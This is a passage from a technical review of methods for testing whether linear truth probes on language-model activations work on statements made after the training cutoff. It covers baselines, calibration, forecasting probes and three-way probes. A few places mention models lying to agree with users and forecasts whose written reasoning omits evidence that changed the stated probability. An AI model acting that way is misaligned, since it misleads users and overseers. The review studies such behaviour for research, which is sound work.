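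Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked whether the probe was only detecting the model's confidence in its next word. They matched early and late names on seven measures of the model's output, including its entropy, and trained new probes. At most word positions, accuracy fell no more than it did with a random sample of the same size. They do not rule out that the direction reflects a broader kind of confidence.

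The experiment fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on artificial names, so it does not show how strong the signal is for real names learned in pretraining. Training order also differs from the date of an event, since text about 1912 can appear on the last day of training. For post-cutoff statements, the difference between seen and unseen names is probably the greater concern.

### Crossing tense with knowability

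Tense can be as informative as a year. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a price would rise. In the original test sets, the word "will" appeared in every unanswerable question and in no answerable one, so a rule that declined any question containing "will" would have scored perfectly.

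Aggarwal therefore wrote 240 new questions that crossed tense with knowability. One answerable question about the future is whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, since answering it requires only the current time. One unknowable question about the present is whether a die that someone has already rolled and covered shows a six.

| Question | Number | Share a tense rule would decline | Share the trained model declined |
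|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, present | 72 | 0% | 3% |
| Answerable, future | 48 | 100% | 0% |
| Unknowable, present | 54 | 0% | 100% |
| Unknowable, future | 66 | 100% | 100% |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations, and on both the trained model did the opposite of what the tense rule predicts. The tense rule would be right on only 138 of the 240 questions (57.5%).

The unknowable questions often contain "fair", "hidden" or "covered", so the model could have learned to react to those words. The result also depended on the answer format, since the model declined only 20% to 28% of the unknowable questions about the present when the format left no room for reasoning. Aggarwal tested the model's answers and not its activations, so the experiment does not show that a probe would pass.

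The design works equally well for probes. A tester can calculate the probe's AUROC for knowability separately for present-tense and future-tense items, so that tense cannot contribute to either figure. If every statement is in the past tense with a fixed date, the tester needs to control for the date in the same way.

### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Existing collections of unanswerable questions are a limited substitute for post-cutoff statements. SelfAware includes questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", and KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions) includes questions about the future and unsolved problems. Seo and colleagues point out that SelfAware gives each question the same label whoever is answering. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable for a small model, a large one and a person alike. A probe can therefore learn the labels without any information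 about what a particular model knows.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that a TF-IDF classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions in each of two benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.94. When trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91. Both benchmarks take their answerable questions from trivia collections and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the two kinds of question also differ in writing style. Similar results on the two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a probe has found something general.

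To see what remained without these cues, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each activation from the question's TF-IDF features and subtracted the prediction:

h′ = h − ĥ(words)

Here h is the activation and ĥ(words) is the part of it that can be predicted from the words, using a rule fitted only on the training folds. New probes trained on h′ reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware across six models, so some signal remains after simple word cues are removed.

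The claim that models represent unknowable questions differently from maths problems with missing information held up less well. Probes trained on SelfAware had been close to chance (0.46 to 0.57) at detecting the maths problems, but after the subtraction they scored above 0.65 in three of the six models. Kamiński and colleagues regard the question as unresolved. They add that the subtraction cannot fully remove a difference in style, and that a set with matched wording would be needed.

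One of their maths datasets, SUM, pairs each solvable problem with a minimally edited version that cannot be solved. With the wording matched this closely, the probes still performed well, but TF-IDF scored only 0.24. This is far below chance, probably because the two versions can land in different folds, so the classifier learns the label of one version and applies it to the other, which has the opposite label. Both members of a pair should therefore go in the same fold.

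### A control design

To address these problems, a test set could use statements whose dates and wording don't reveal whether the model has grounds for an answer. For a model with a December 2024 cutoff, these could be statements about hosts of the Eurovision Song Contest.

| | The model has grounds for an answer | The model has little or no basis for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Malmö hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 2024. | The Hague hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 1976. |
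| After the cutoff | Basel hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 2025. | Vienna hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 2026. |

The organisers had chosen Basel by the cutoff, but Vienna became a candidate only after Austria won in May 2025. The 1976 statement belongs in the right-hand column only if the model fails when asked about it in several ways. Swapping the cities within a row gives false statements with the same names. All four cities were familiar long before the cutoff.

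The tester needs events with different lead times, because with only one contest, the year still identifies the column within the bottom row. For example, the International Olympic Committee chose Milan and Cortina in 2019 to host the 2026 Winter Olympics, so a statement about those Games puts the year 2026 in the left-hand column. The set also needs several predicates, each appearing in all four cells.

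The tester then measures how well the probe separates the columns within each row. For a truth probe, the tester can use how close each score is to 0.5. The scores should move towards 0.5 from left to right in both rows if they depend on the model's knowledge, but change mainly between the rows if they depend on the date.

All statements about one event, including negations and false versions, should go in the same fold. Where possible, no name should appear in both training and test folds. In one book dataset that Das and colleagues examined, a word-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.80 when no author appeared in both the training and test data.

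The text-only baselines should use the same folds as the probe. They should include a TF-IDF classifier and a classifier that uses the year, length, tense and number of capitalised words. Word counts can miss information that any language model would extract from the question, such as how famous a person is, so a probe on a second model's activations is a stronger control. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. On complete test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well.

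This comparison can also hide a real signal, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but no consistent advantage on maths problems.

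A tester can create such disagreements on purpose by using models with different cutoffs. A statement about an event in 2015 is settled for a version of ChronoGPT trained up to 2020 but not for one trained up to 2012, although the words are identical. The tester could train a probe for each version on facts from before 1999 and check whether the year when its scores start to change moves with the cutoff.

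The main result should be the probe's margin over the strongest baseline, reported with both scores. If the baseline is 95.2% accurate, as it was for dates in ConfabQA, the probe can add at most 4.8 points. A small positive margin can arise by chance, because testers usually choose the best of many layers. With shuffled labels in the ConfabQA paper, the best layer still beat a TF-IDF baseline by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one run out of 20. The tester should repeat this shuffle on the new test set and calculate the margin's uncertainty by resampling whole events.

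## Training the probe on settled facts or on resolved outcomes

The tester can train the probe on settled facts and apply it unchanged to post-cutoff statements. Alternatively, the tester can train it on post-cutoff statements whose outcomes are now public, then test it on statements about different events of the same kind.

| | Frozen probe trained on settled facts | Probe trained on resolved outcomes |
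|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether an existing truth signal extends to statements without a recorded answer | Whether the activations contain anything that predicts these outcomes |
| Possible sources of a good score | Truth, consensus or plausibility | Any of these, plus topic, phrasing and type of question |
| Calibration | No particular reason to expect it | May come from the labels |
| Resolved statements needed | Only for testing | For training and testing |

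The difference in calibration follows from the training loss. If a logistic probe has a constant term and no penalty on large weights, minimizing its loss makes its average score on the training statements equal the base rate. Otherwise, a small change to the constant would lower the loss further. If 37% of the training labels are 1, the scores average 0.37 even if the activations contain nothing useful.

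Settled facts give the probe no guidance on how to score uncertain cases. If the probe can completely separate the true statements from the false ones, larger weights always reduce the loss, so the scores move towards 0 and 1 until a penalty on large weights stops them. When the frozen probe gives a forecast a score of 0.9, that number depends partly on the size of the penalty, so the ranking of the statements is more informative than the scores themselves.

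### How far truth directions transfer

No published study appears to have applied a frozen truth probe to post-cutoff statements. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* comes closest, but it trained its correctness probes on part of the question set it also used to test them. The available evidence on transfer comes from settled facts and arithmetic.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on one task and tested them on others. Their simplest tasks use single statements about cities, negated statements, and pairs of statements joined by "and". Harder tasks require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Three other tasks use arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

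At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the single statements also worked on the negations and pairs, but did much worse on longer lists. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first probe did not detect. Changing the subject mattered less. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. Post-cutoff statements may be more like the list-counting tasks, because judging them means combining several pieces of evidence instead of recalling one fact.

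The prompt also affects which truth direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. At some layers, probes trained on the bare statements did much worse on the same statements with the question added. A tester should therefore choose the layer and prompt using only settled facts, then use the same ones for the post-cutoff statements.

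Unusual wording may cause a separate problem. Haller and colleagues tested reworded and misspelt statements on ten models and measured the perplexity of each version, which is high when the model gives the words low probability. AUROC generally fell as perplexity rose, and fell about as steeply on questions that the model had answered correctly. They trained new probes for each version, so the drop reflects activations that are harder to separate, not just probes that fail to transfer. A frozen probe tested on post-cutoff statements could have both problems.

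Perplexity does not fully explain the drops in AUROC, because translation into French and Spanish barely changed perplexity but reduced AUROC more than the other alterations did. Still, a tester can check whether the probe works on settled facts with about the same perplexity as the post-cutoff statements.

A probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that the model has no general truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two sets of lies. In one set, the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation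 and counted as the lie.

A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, using a direction that training on only one kind of truth had failed to find. A tester should therefore train the probe on several kinds of settled fact. Base models may also work better. On lies told to agree with the user, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

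### Training on facts that the model knows

A frozen probe also needs training labels that match what the model has learned, which rules out facts that were too obscure for it to learn.

Researchers often train probes on a model's own right and wrong answers. Most of the right answers come from questions the model knows, and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so a probe could learn to recognise whether the model knows the answer to a question instead of whether a given answer is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Inside-Out* with a method they call knowledge-aware probing.

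Gekhman and colleagues take the positive and negative examples from the same question. They keep questions that the model answers correctly when it always chooses the most likely next token, and that answer is the positive example. They then draw 200 more answers with a setting that makes unlikely words more common, and pick a wrong one as the negative example. The training set has 500 questions on each of four subjects: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The advice is based on reasoning, because they did not test whether the alternatives do worse.

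Testers can adapt the method to true/false statements. They can ask the model in several ways which country each city is in, and drop the cities it places wrongly. They can write the false statements using wrong countries the model sometimes names. The model should assign these statements a higher probability than ones that use random countries, so the probe can rely less on how likely the text is.

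When a probe is trained on resolved outcomes, every training pair comes from a question whose answer the model does not know, except where the event was predictable. The probe cannot learn from such pairs how the model represents a truth it knows, but it may learn what evidence or wording tends to go with each outcome.

Mixing the two kinds of training data is also risky. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, relabeled invented statements as "true", retrained truth probes, and counted how many real truths the probes no longer accepted. They also ran a version of the test with prompts. Across 21 models, unfamiliar inventions such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" generally caused more of these reversals than statements from well-known fiction, particularly in the prompting test. Training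 on resolved outcomes that contain names new to the model could similarly change how a probe treats settled facts.

### A probe trained on forecasting outcomes

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on forecasting questions from OpenForesight, the dataset built from news reports. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B further on forecasting questions.

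Each prompt contained a question, some background and usually five retrieved news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave a short answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. Another language model compared the answer with the recorded outcome, and the result became the probe's label. A label of 1 therefore means that the forecasting model's answer was right, not that a particular statement is true.

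The probes used the activations from all tokens up to a chosen point in the response. Sarfati and colleagues compared three ways of combining N activations h₁, …, h_N:

- Mean pooling takes the average, (1/N) Σ hᵢ.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σ aᵢhᵢ, where each weight aᵢ is proportional to exp(q · hᵢ) and training sets the list of numbers q.
- Covariance pooling computes (1/N) Σ (Lᵀhᵢ)(Rᵀhᵢ)ᵀ. The trained matrices L and R each reduce an activation to 64 numbers, and the result records how these numbers vary together across the text.

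A final linear layer and the logistic function turned each result into a score. The training data had one response per question, and the test data had ten responses to each of 302 questions. The test questions resolved from May 2025 onwards, after Alibaba released Qwen3-8B, so the base model could not have learned the outcomes.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes at all 36 layers and seven points in the response. They chose covariance pooling at layer 21, near the end of the reasoning. They based this choice on the test-question scores they report for every combination of layer and point, which may make the selected probe look slightly better than it is.

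| Model and test questions | Probe AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC | Probe calibration error | Stated confidence calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, OpenForesight | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | – | – | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | – | 0.587 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, OpenForesight | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
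| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForesight | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the main test set, the probe ranked right and wrong answers no better than the model's stated confidence did, but the probe's calibration error was less than half as large. The model was overconfident mostly when it gave high probabilities. Its answers were right 70% of the time when it gave a probability of about 93%, and 44% of the time when it gave about 75%.

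The probe was also better calibrated on the Sky Sports and Al Jazeera questions, which differ from the training questions in theme and format. The advantage was smaller on both, at 0.025 and 0.038. The Sky Sports prompts contain no news articles, so the probe's advantage there does not depend on retrieved text.

Zhipu AI's GLM models had no special training for these experiments. On the full test set, both probes ranked answers better than the models' stated confidence did. However, the models often wrote a draft answer or probability in their reasoning, where the probes could pick it up. The paper calls this leakage, although it exposes the model's own judgement rather than the outcome.

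For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of the 2,960 test responses had no draft answer and a usable stated probability. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than the stated probability's, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so the advantage may be due to chance. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 responses remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed those with an early probability, and the advantage was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. Some outcomes could have been in the training data, because Zhipu released GLM-4.7-Flash in January 2026, after the test questions had resolved, and GLM-4.5-Air in July 2025, after many of them had.

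Probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, so drafts in the reasoning cannot explain this result. Because all ten responses to a question share the same prompt, the probe gives them the same score whether they are right or wrong. It can detect that a question is easy but, unlike a truth probe, it cannot score a correct answer above an incorrect one.

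### Does the model know more than it says?

Sarfati and colleagues interpret the calibration results as evidence that the model has a reliable internal estimate of its confidence but reports it badly. A simpler explanation for the Eternis-Forecaster 8B results is that the probe received thousands of labels showing how often the model's forecasts were right. Someone with the same labels could correct the stated probabilities without looking at any activations.

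For example, they could replace a stated 0.93 with 0.70 and a stated 0.75 with 0.44. The corrected numbers match the observed frequencies better and keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. In the main result, the probe and the stated confidence also differ in calibration but not in AUROC.

Equal AUROCs don't prove that the probe and the stated confidence contain the same information, since they could each rank different answers correctly. For forecasting, the paper's appendices omit a needed control, which is stated confidence recalibrated on the same responses used to train the probe. A tester could recalibrate it with isotonic regression, which fits corrected probabilities to the outcomes without letting them fall as stated confidence rises. If the corrected probabilities had the same calibration error as the probe, the calibration result would provide no evidence of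 hidden confidence. The tester should also check whether adding the probe's score to the corrected probability improves predictions on new events.

The paper includes this control in a separate experiment on competition mathematics. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence well, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used the response's token probabilities. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe was better than recalibrated token probabilities on both measures. The value of a probe's calibration therefore depends on the model and on the alternative it is compared with.

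Recalibration cannot explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air, because the probe kept its ranking advantage after responses with an early probability were removed. The activations contained useful information that the stated confidence lacked. That information may still have been in the text of the prompt or the reasoning. Reasoning length did not explain the result, but Sarfati and colleagues do not report comparing the probe with a classifier that reads all the text.

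A probe may do only slightly better, or no better, than a classifier that uses only the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes trained on whether a model's final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the reasoning text, such as the number and length of sentences, reached 0.77 to 0.78. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a probe beat simple word-based methods but, when comparing answers to different questions, did not beat a fine-tuned language model that read the same text.

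The probe may also succeed partly by detecting whether the news articles contain the answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on only 26% to 33% when they did not. If 10% of the prompts contain the answer, and the model is right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 36%, close to the 37% that Sarfati and colleagues measured. Prompts containing the answer would then account for 25% of its right answers and 1.6% of its wrong ones. A probe that detected only whether the articles contain the answer would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.016)/2 = 0.62.

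A simple text classifier can't measure this directly, because it would need the correct answer. But it could detect when several articles point to the same answer. Because that agreement is in the prompt, a probe could also detect it, even if the model had no hidden knowledge of the event.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B often has no hidden answer. Sarfati and colleagues made it answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, this answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, the right one was usually absent from the other answers to which the model gave high probability. Sarfati and colleagues call the confident errors genuine ignorance.

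Gekhman and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models can encode more knowledge than their outputs show, but only for settled facts. They collected up to 1,000 different answers per question from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared how often the probe and several measures based on the model's output ranked correct answers above incorrect ones for the same question. The probe did better for every combination of three models and four subjects. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

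Recognising that a question is easy does not help a probe in that comparison. A tester could make the same comparison with forecasts by giving the model two rival outcomes of one event and comparing the probe's scores with the model's stated probabilities. Over many events, the probe would need to favour the eventual outcome more often than the stated probabilities do. Even this would show only that the model had used the available evidence better internally than in its stated probabilities, since the model could not have known the outcome.

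### Removing evidence from the prompt

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how Eternis-Forecaster 8B responds to the removal of evidence from its prompt. For 354 questions, they removed the news articles one at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the original prompts. They averaged the model's stated probability over three responses to each prompt and measured how much its written reasoning changed, counting a change only if it was larger than the usual variation between responses to the same prompt.

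Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning did not change beyond this variation. The sizes of the changes in probability and reasoning correlated at only 0.215.

They then measured the same changes with a correctness probe that used attention pooling at layer 20. They combined these comparisons with 489 others in which they had added a misleading article written by another model. Across all 1,792 cases, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.565 with the change in stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of all cases and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed.

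These results support using the probe to find evidence that influenced a forecast but doesn't appear in the reasoning. They are much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the missing article's effect did appear in the model's stated probability, though not in its explanation. The comparison between 0.565 and 0.215 is also uneven, because the first figure relates two measures of confidence and the second relates confidence to the similarity of two texts.

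The misleading articles show that a probe can agree with the model's stated probability without tracking truth. On 81.2% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it openly. If an article makes the model more confident in a wrong answer, a good correctness probe should give that answer a lower score. But this test would count a probe as successful if its score rose with the stated probability. Testers of truth probes should therefore compare changes in the score with outcomes as well as with the model's forecasts.

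### Correctness probes that see only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' work is a useful comparison because their prompts contained no retrieved articles. They trained probes on trivia questions and applied them unchanged to several other subjects. Each probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on questions it answered correctly and on those it answered incorrectly. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used another model's embedding of the question. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

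| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The probe did best on all the factual questions, but it was no better than chance on multi-step mathematics problems. For the other five models, the text classifier beat the probe on trivia but did worse on birth years and cities. The classifier may have learned which trivia topics were hard for the model, which would not help with a new subject.

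On factual questions, then, the model's activations contained information about its chances of answering correctly that its stated confidence lacked. The probe had no similar ranking advantage in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, possibly because forecasting training had made that model's stated confidence more informative. The advantage in GLM-4.5-Air, which had no such training from Eternis, is consistent with this explanation. But the tasks and prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

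These probes produce unbounded scores, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test calibration. They found that questions to which models answered "I don't know" had particularly low scores. On post-cutoff questions, such a probe might therefore mostly detect that the model is about to decline to answer.

### Comparing both kinds of probe on the same events

A tester can train both kinds of probe and compare them on the same later events. The resolved statements should be split by date, with the earlier events used for fitting and the later ones for testing. The tester can then compare:

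- the frozen truth probe with its original scores;
- the same probe with its scores recalibrated on the earlier outcomes;
- a new probe trained on the earlier outcomes;
- the model's stated probability for each statement, recalibrated on the same outcomes;
- a text-only baseline trained on the same outcomes.

To recalibrate a frozen probe on resolved outcomes, the tester fits only two numbers, a and b, in p = σ(az + b), where z is the probe's weighted sum before the logistic function σ. If a is positive, the ranking stays the same, so any improvement comes from rescaling the original signal. If a is negative, the probe ranked the earlier outcomes backwards, and the tester should report a failure to transfer even if the reversed scores predict later events well.

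If the probe trained on outcomes ranks later events better than the frozen probe, the activations contain predictive information that the frozen probe does not use. That information may have nothing to do with truth, so the new probe also needs to beat the text-only baseline. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 statements perfectly, so its accuracy on the outcomes it was trained on is not evidence that it can predict later ones.

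The probe may still need only a manageable number of resolved statements. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results from as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Outcomes are probably harder to learn from, though, because even an ideal forecast is often wrong. The tester should therefore repeat the training with different numbers of earlier events and check whether performance on later ones is still improving.

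## Telling ignorance, chance and a weak probe apart

A truth probe that works well on settled facts may still give many post-cutoff statements scores near 0.5. The model may have learned nothing that supports either the statement or its negation, as with a claim about a place it has never encountered. The evidence may favour neither side, as with a coin toss. Or the model's activations may distinguish true from false for this kind of statement, but the probe may fail to detect the difference. More training data could fill the gap in the model's knowledge, and a better probe could detect the difference in its activations, but neither would make a coin toss predictable.

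Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that an uncalibrated score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak. Calibration alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because even a useless probe can be calibrated.

### Ruling out a weak probe

A tester can first run the probe on statements about settled facts, worded the same way. If the post-cutoff statements are about hosts of the Eurovision Song Contest, the probe should separate true from false statements about earlier contests whose hosts the model can name. If it scores those statements near 0.5 too, the probe is too weak.

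Comparing the probe with other methods on the same model also helps. Haller and colleagues compared a linear probe with a three-layer neural network on the activations and with P(True), which uses only the model's output. For P(True), they asked the model whether a statement was true or false and divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of the two answers. If either alternative separates true from false post-cutoff statements and the linear probe does not, the model has information that the probe misses.

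Finally, the tester can put the answer in the prompt, for example "The organisers chose Vienna over Innsbruck for 2026". The score for "Vienna hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 2026" should then rise, and the score for the same statement about Innsbruck should fall. A probe that only responds to repeated names would not pass, because the prompt names both cities. If the model now answers correctly but the scores stay near 0.5, the probe is weak.

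A probe that passes these checks may still not give 0.5 when the model has no information about whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a probe based on the difference between the average activations of true and false statements in Llama-3-8B, and it confidently classified most statements about invented cities as true or false. To fix this, they use a probe with a third class.

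### A three-way probe

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the classes by the support that the model's knowledge K gives to a statement φ and to its negation ¬φ:

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both values are below their thresholds.

The two values need not add up to 1. Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. A claim about an invented city might have support of 0.05 for true and 0.05 for false, while a claim about a coin toss might have 0.5 for each. Both count as "neither", so the definition separates what the model knows from what it doesn't, but does not distinguish ignorance from chance. The thresholds are not used in training. The true and false examples come from real facts, and the "neither" examples are statements with invented names.

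The probe uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement, because the signal may be strongest before the final full stop. Nobody knows in advance which token carries it, so training has three stages:

1. A linear classifier learns from whole statements. For statements outside the target class, every token should score −1 or lower. For a statement of n tokens inside the class, only the average score has to reach (2 − n)/n, which is the average label if one token counts as +1 and the rest as −1. With eight tokens, that is −0.75.
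2. This classifier scores each token of the statements in the target class. A token keeps a positive label only if it is among the highest-scoring ones and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. An ordinary linear classifier learns from the individual tokens and their new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one classifier to separate true statements from all the others, another for false statements and another for "neither". They then rescale the three scores and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

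p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the rescaled score for class k. Because each class has its own direction, a statement can score low on "true" without scoring high on "false".

The last step, conformal prediction, turns the probabilities into a set of labels that the probe cannot rule out. For each candidate label y, it calculates how poorly the label fits:

s(y) = [1 − (p_y − highest probability of any other label)] / 2

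It then compares s(y) with the scores that the correct labels received on a separate calibration set. With n calibration statements, the label's p-value is

ψ(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(y)) / (1 + n)

The label stays in the set if ψ(y) exceeds 0.1. Here is an invented example with 99 calibration statements:

| Label | Probability | s(y) | Calibration scores at least as high | ψ(y) | In the set? |
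|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.55 | 0.400 | 30 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.600 | 14 | 0.15 | Yes |
| False | 0.10 | 0.725 | 5 | 0.06 | No |

The set contains both "true" and "neither", so the probe abstains. If only eight calibration scores had reached 0.6, ψ for "neither" would have been 0.09 and the probe would have answered "true". If only eight had reached 0.4, the set would have been empty, which would suggest that the statement is unlike anything in the calibration set. A set containing only "neither" is therefore evidence about the model, but an abstention is a reason to doubt the probe.

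The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, but only on average and only if new statements come from the same mix as the calibration set. In the paper's city dataset, 24% of the statements are "neither". The probe could meet the guarantee by including the correct label for 98% of the true and false statements but only 65% of the "neither" ones. Post-cutoff statements come from a different mix, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them unless the calibration set also consists of such statements.

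### Results on 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every classification is right and about 0 if the classifications are random. The table gives averages over the models, at each probe's best layer.

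| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way probe, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Mean-difference probe, abstentions counted as "neither" | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

When the three-way probe is allowed to abstain, its averages rise to 0.99, 0.87 and 0.89, but these figures exclude the statements it abstained on.

The comparison favours the three-way probe, because the mean-difference probe had no "neither" examples in training. A fairer rival is a simpler three-way classifier that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on the final token alone. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two:

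| Training set | Three-way probe, all statements | Three-way probe, without abstentions | Simple classifier, final token | Simple classifier, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Medicines | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Words | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

The simple classifier, applied to the final token, transfers almost as well as the full method when the full method is scored on all statements. Most of the full method's apparent advantage in transfer comes from leaving out the hard cases. Its training on every token helps when the classifier must find the claim within a text. A tester could reasonably begin with the simple classifier for short post-cutoff statements from a fixed template.

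Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added the "true" direction to the models' activations midway through a statement. At the larger of the two strengths they tested, this affected the probabilities of the correct ending and a random ending differently in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. They did not run this test on the "neither" direction, so there is no comparable evidence that the models use it.

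### Does a post-cutoff statement belong in "neither"?

The "neither" examples are a poor match for most post-cutoff statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names such as Staakess from the letter patterns of real ones and discarded any that turned up in reference lists or, for places and medicines, web searches. The third signal could therefore just be unfamiliarity with the names. Transfer between datasets does not rule this out, because all three use invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using data from after a model's cutoff to get more natural examples.

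"Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2024" differs in that the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023 includes a lot about everyone involved, and this evidence gives the statement a fair degree of support. The statement counts as "neither" under the definition with thresholds of 0.8, but its activations may be far from those for Staakess and could lie between those for true and false statements.

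A tester can measure this directly. Let m_T, m_F and m_N be the average activations for known truths, known falsehoods and statements with invented names. Let n be the part of m_N − m_F that is perpendicular to m_T − m_F. Each new activation h then has two coordinates:

t = (h − m_F) · (m_T − m_F) / |m_T − m_F|²

u = (h − m_F) · n / |n|²

Known falsehoods average t = 0 and known truths average t = 1, and both average u = 0. Statements with invented names average u = 1. The tester can calculate t and u for later-resolved statements whose crowd forecasts at the cutoff are spread evenly from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

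| What the activations represent | Expected t | Expected u |
|---|---|---|
| Graded support between true and false | Rises with the crowd forecast | Near 0 at every forecast |
| A separate state for insufficient support | Close to 0 or 1 for strong forecasts | Highest for forecasts near 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar names | No fixed relation to the forecast | High only when names are new |
| A late date | No fixed relation to the forecast | High for all late dates, even for near-certain outcomes |

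The tester should look at the t of each statement as well as the average, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every statement has a t of 0.5, or that half of them look true and half look false.

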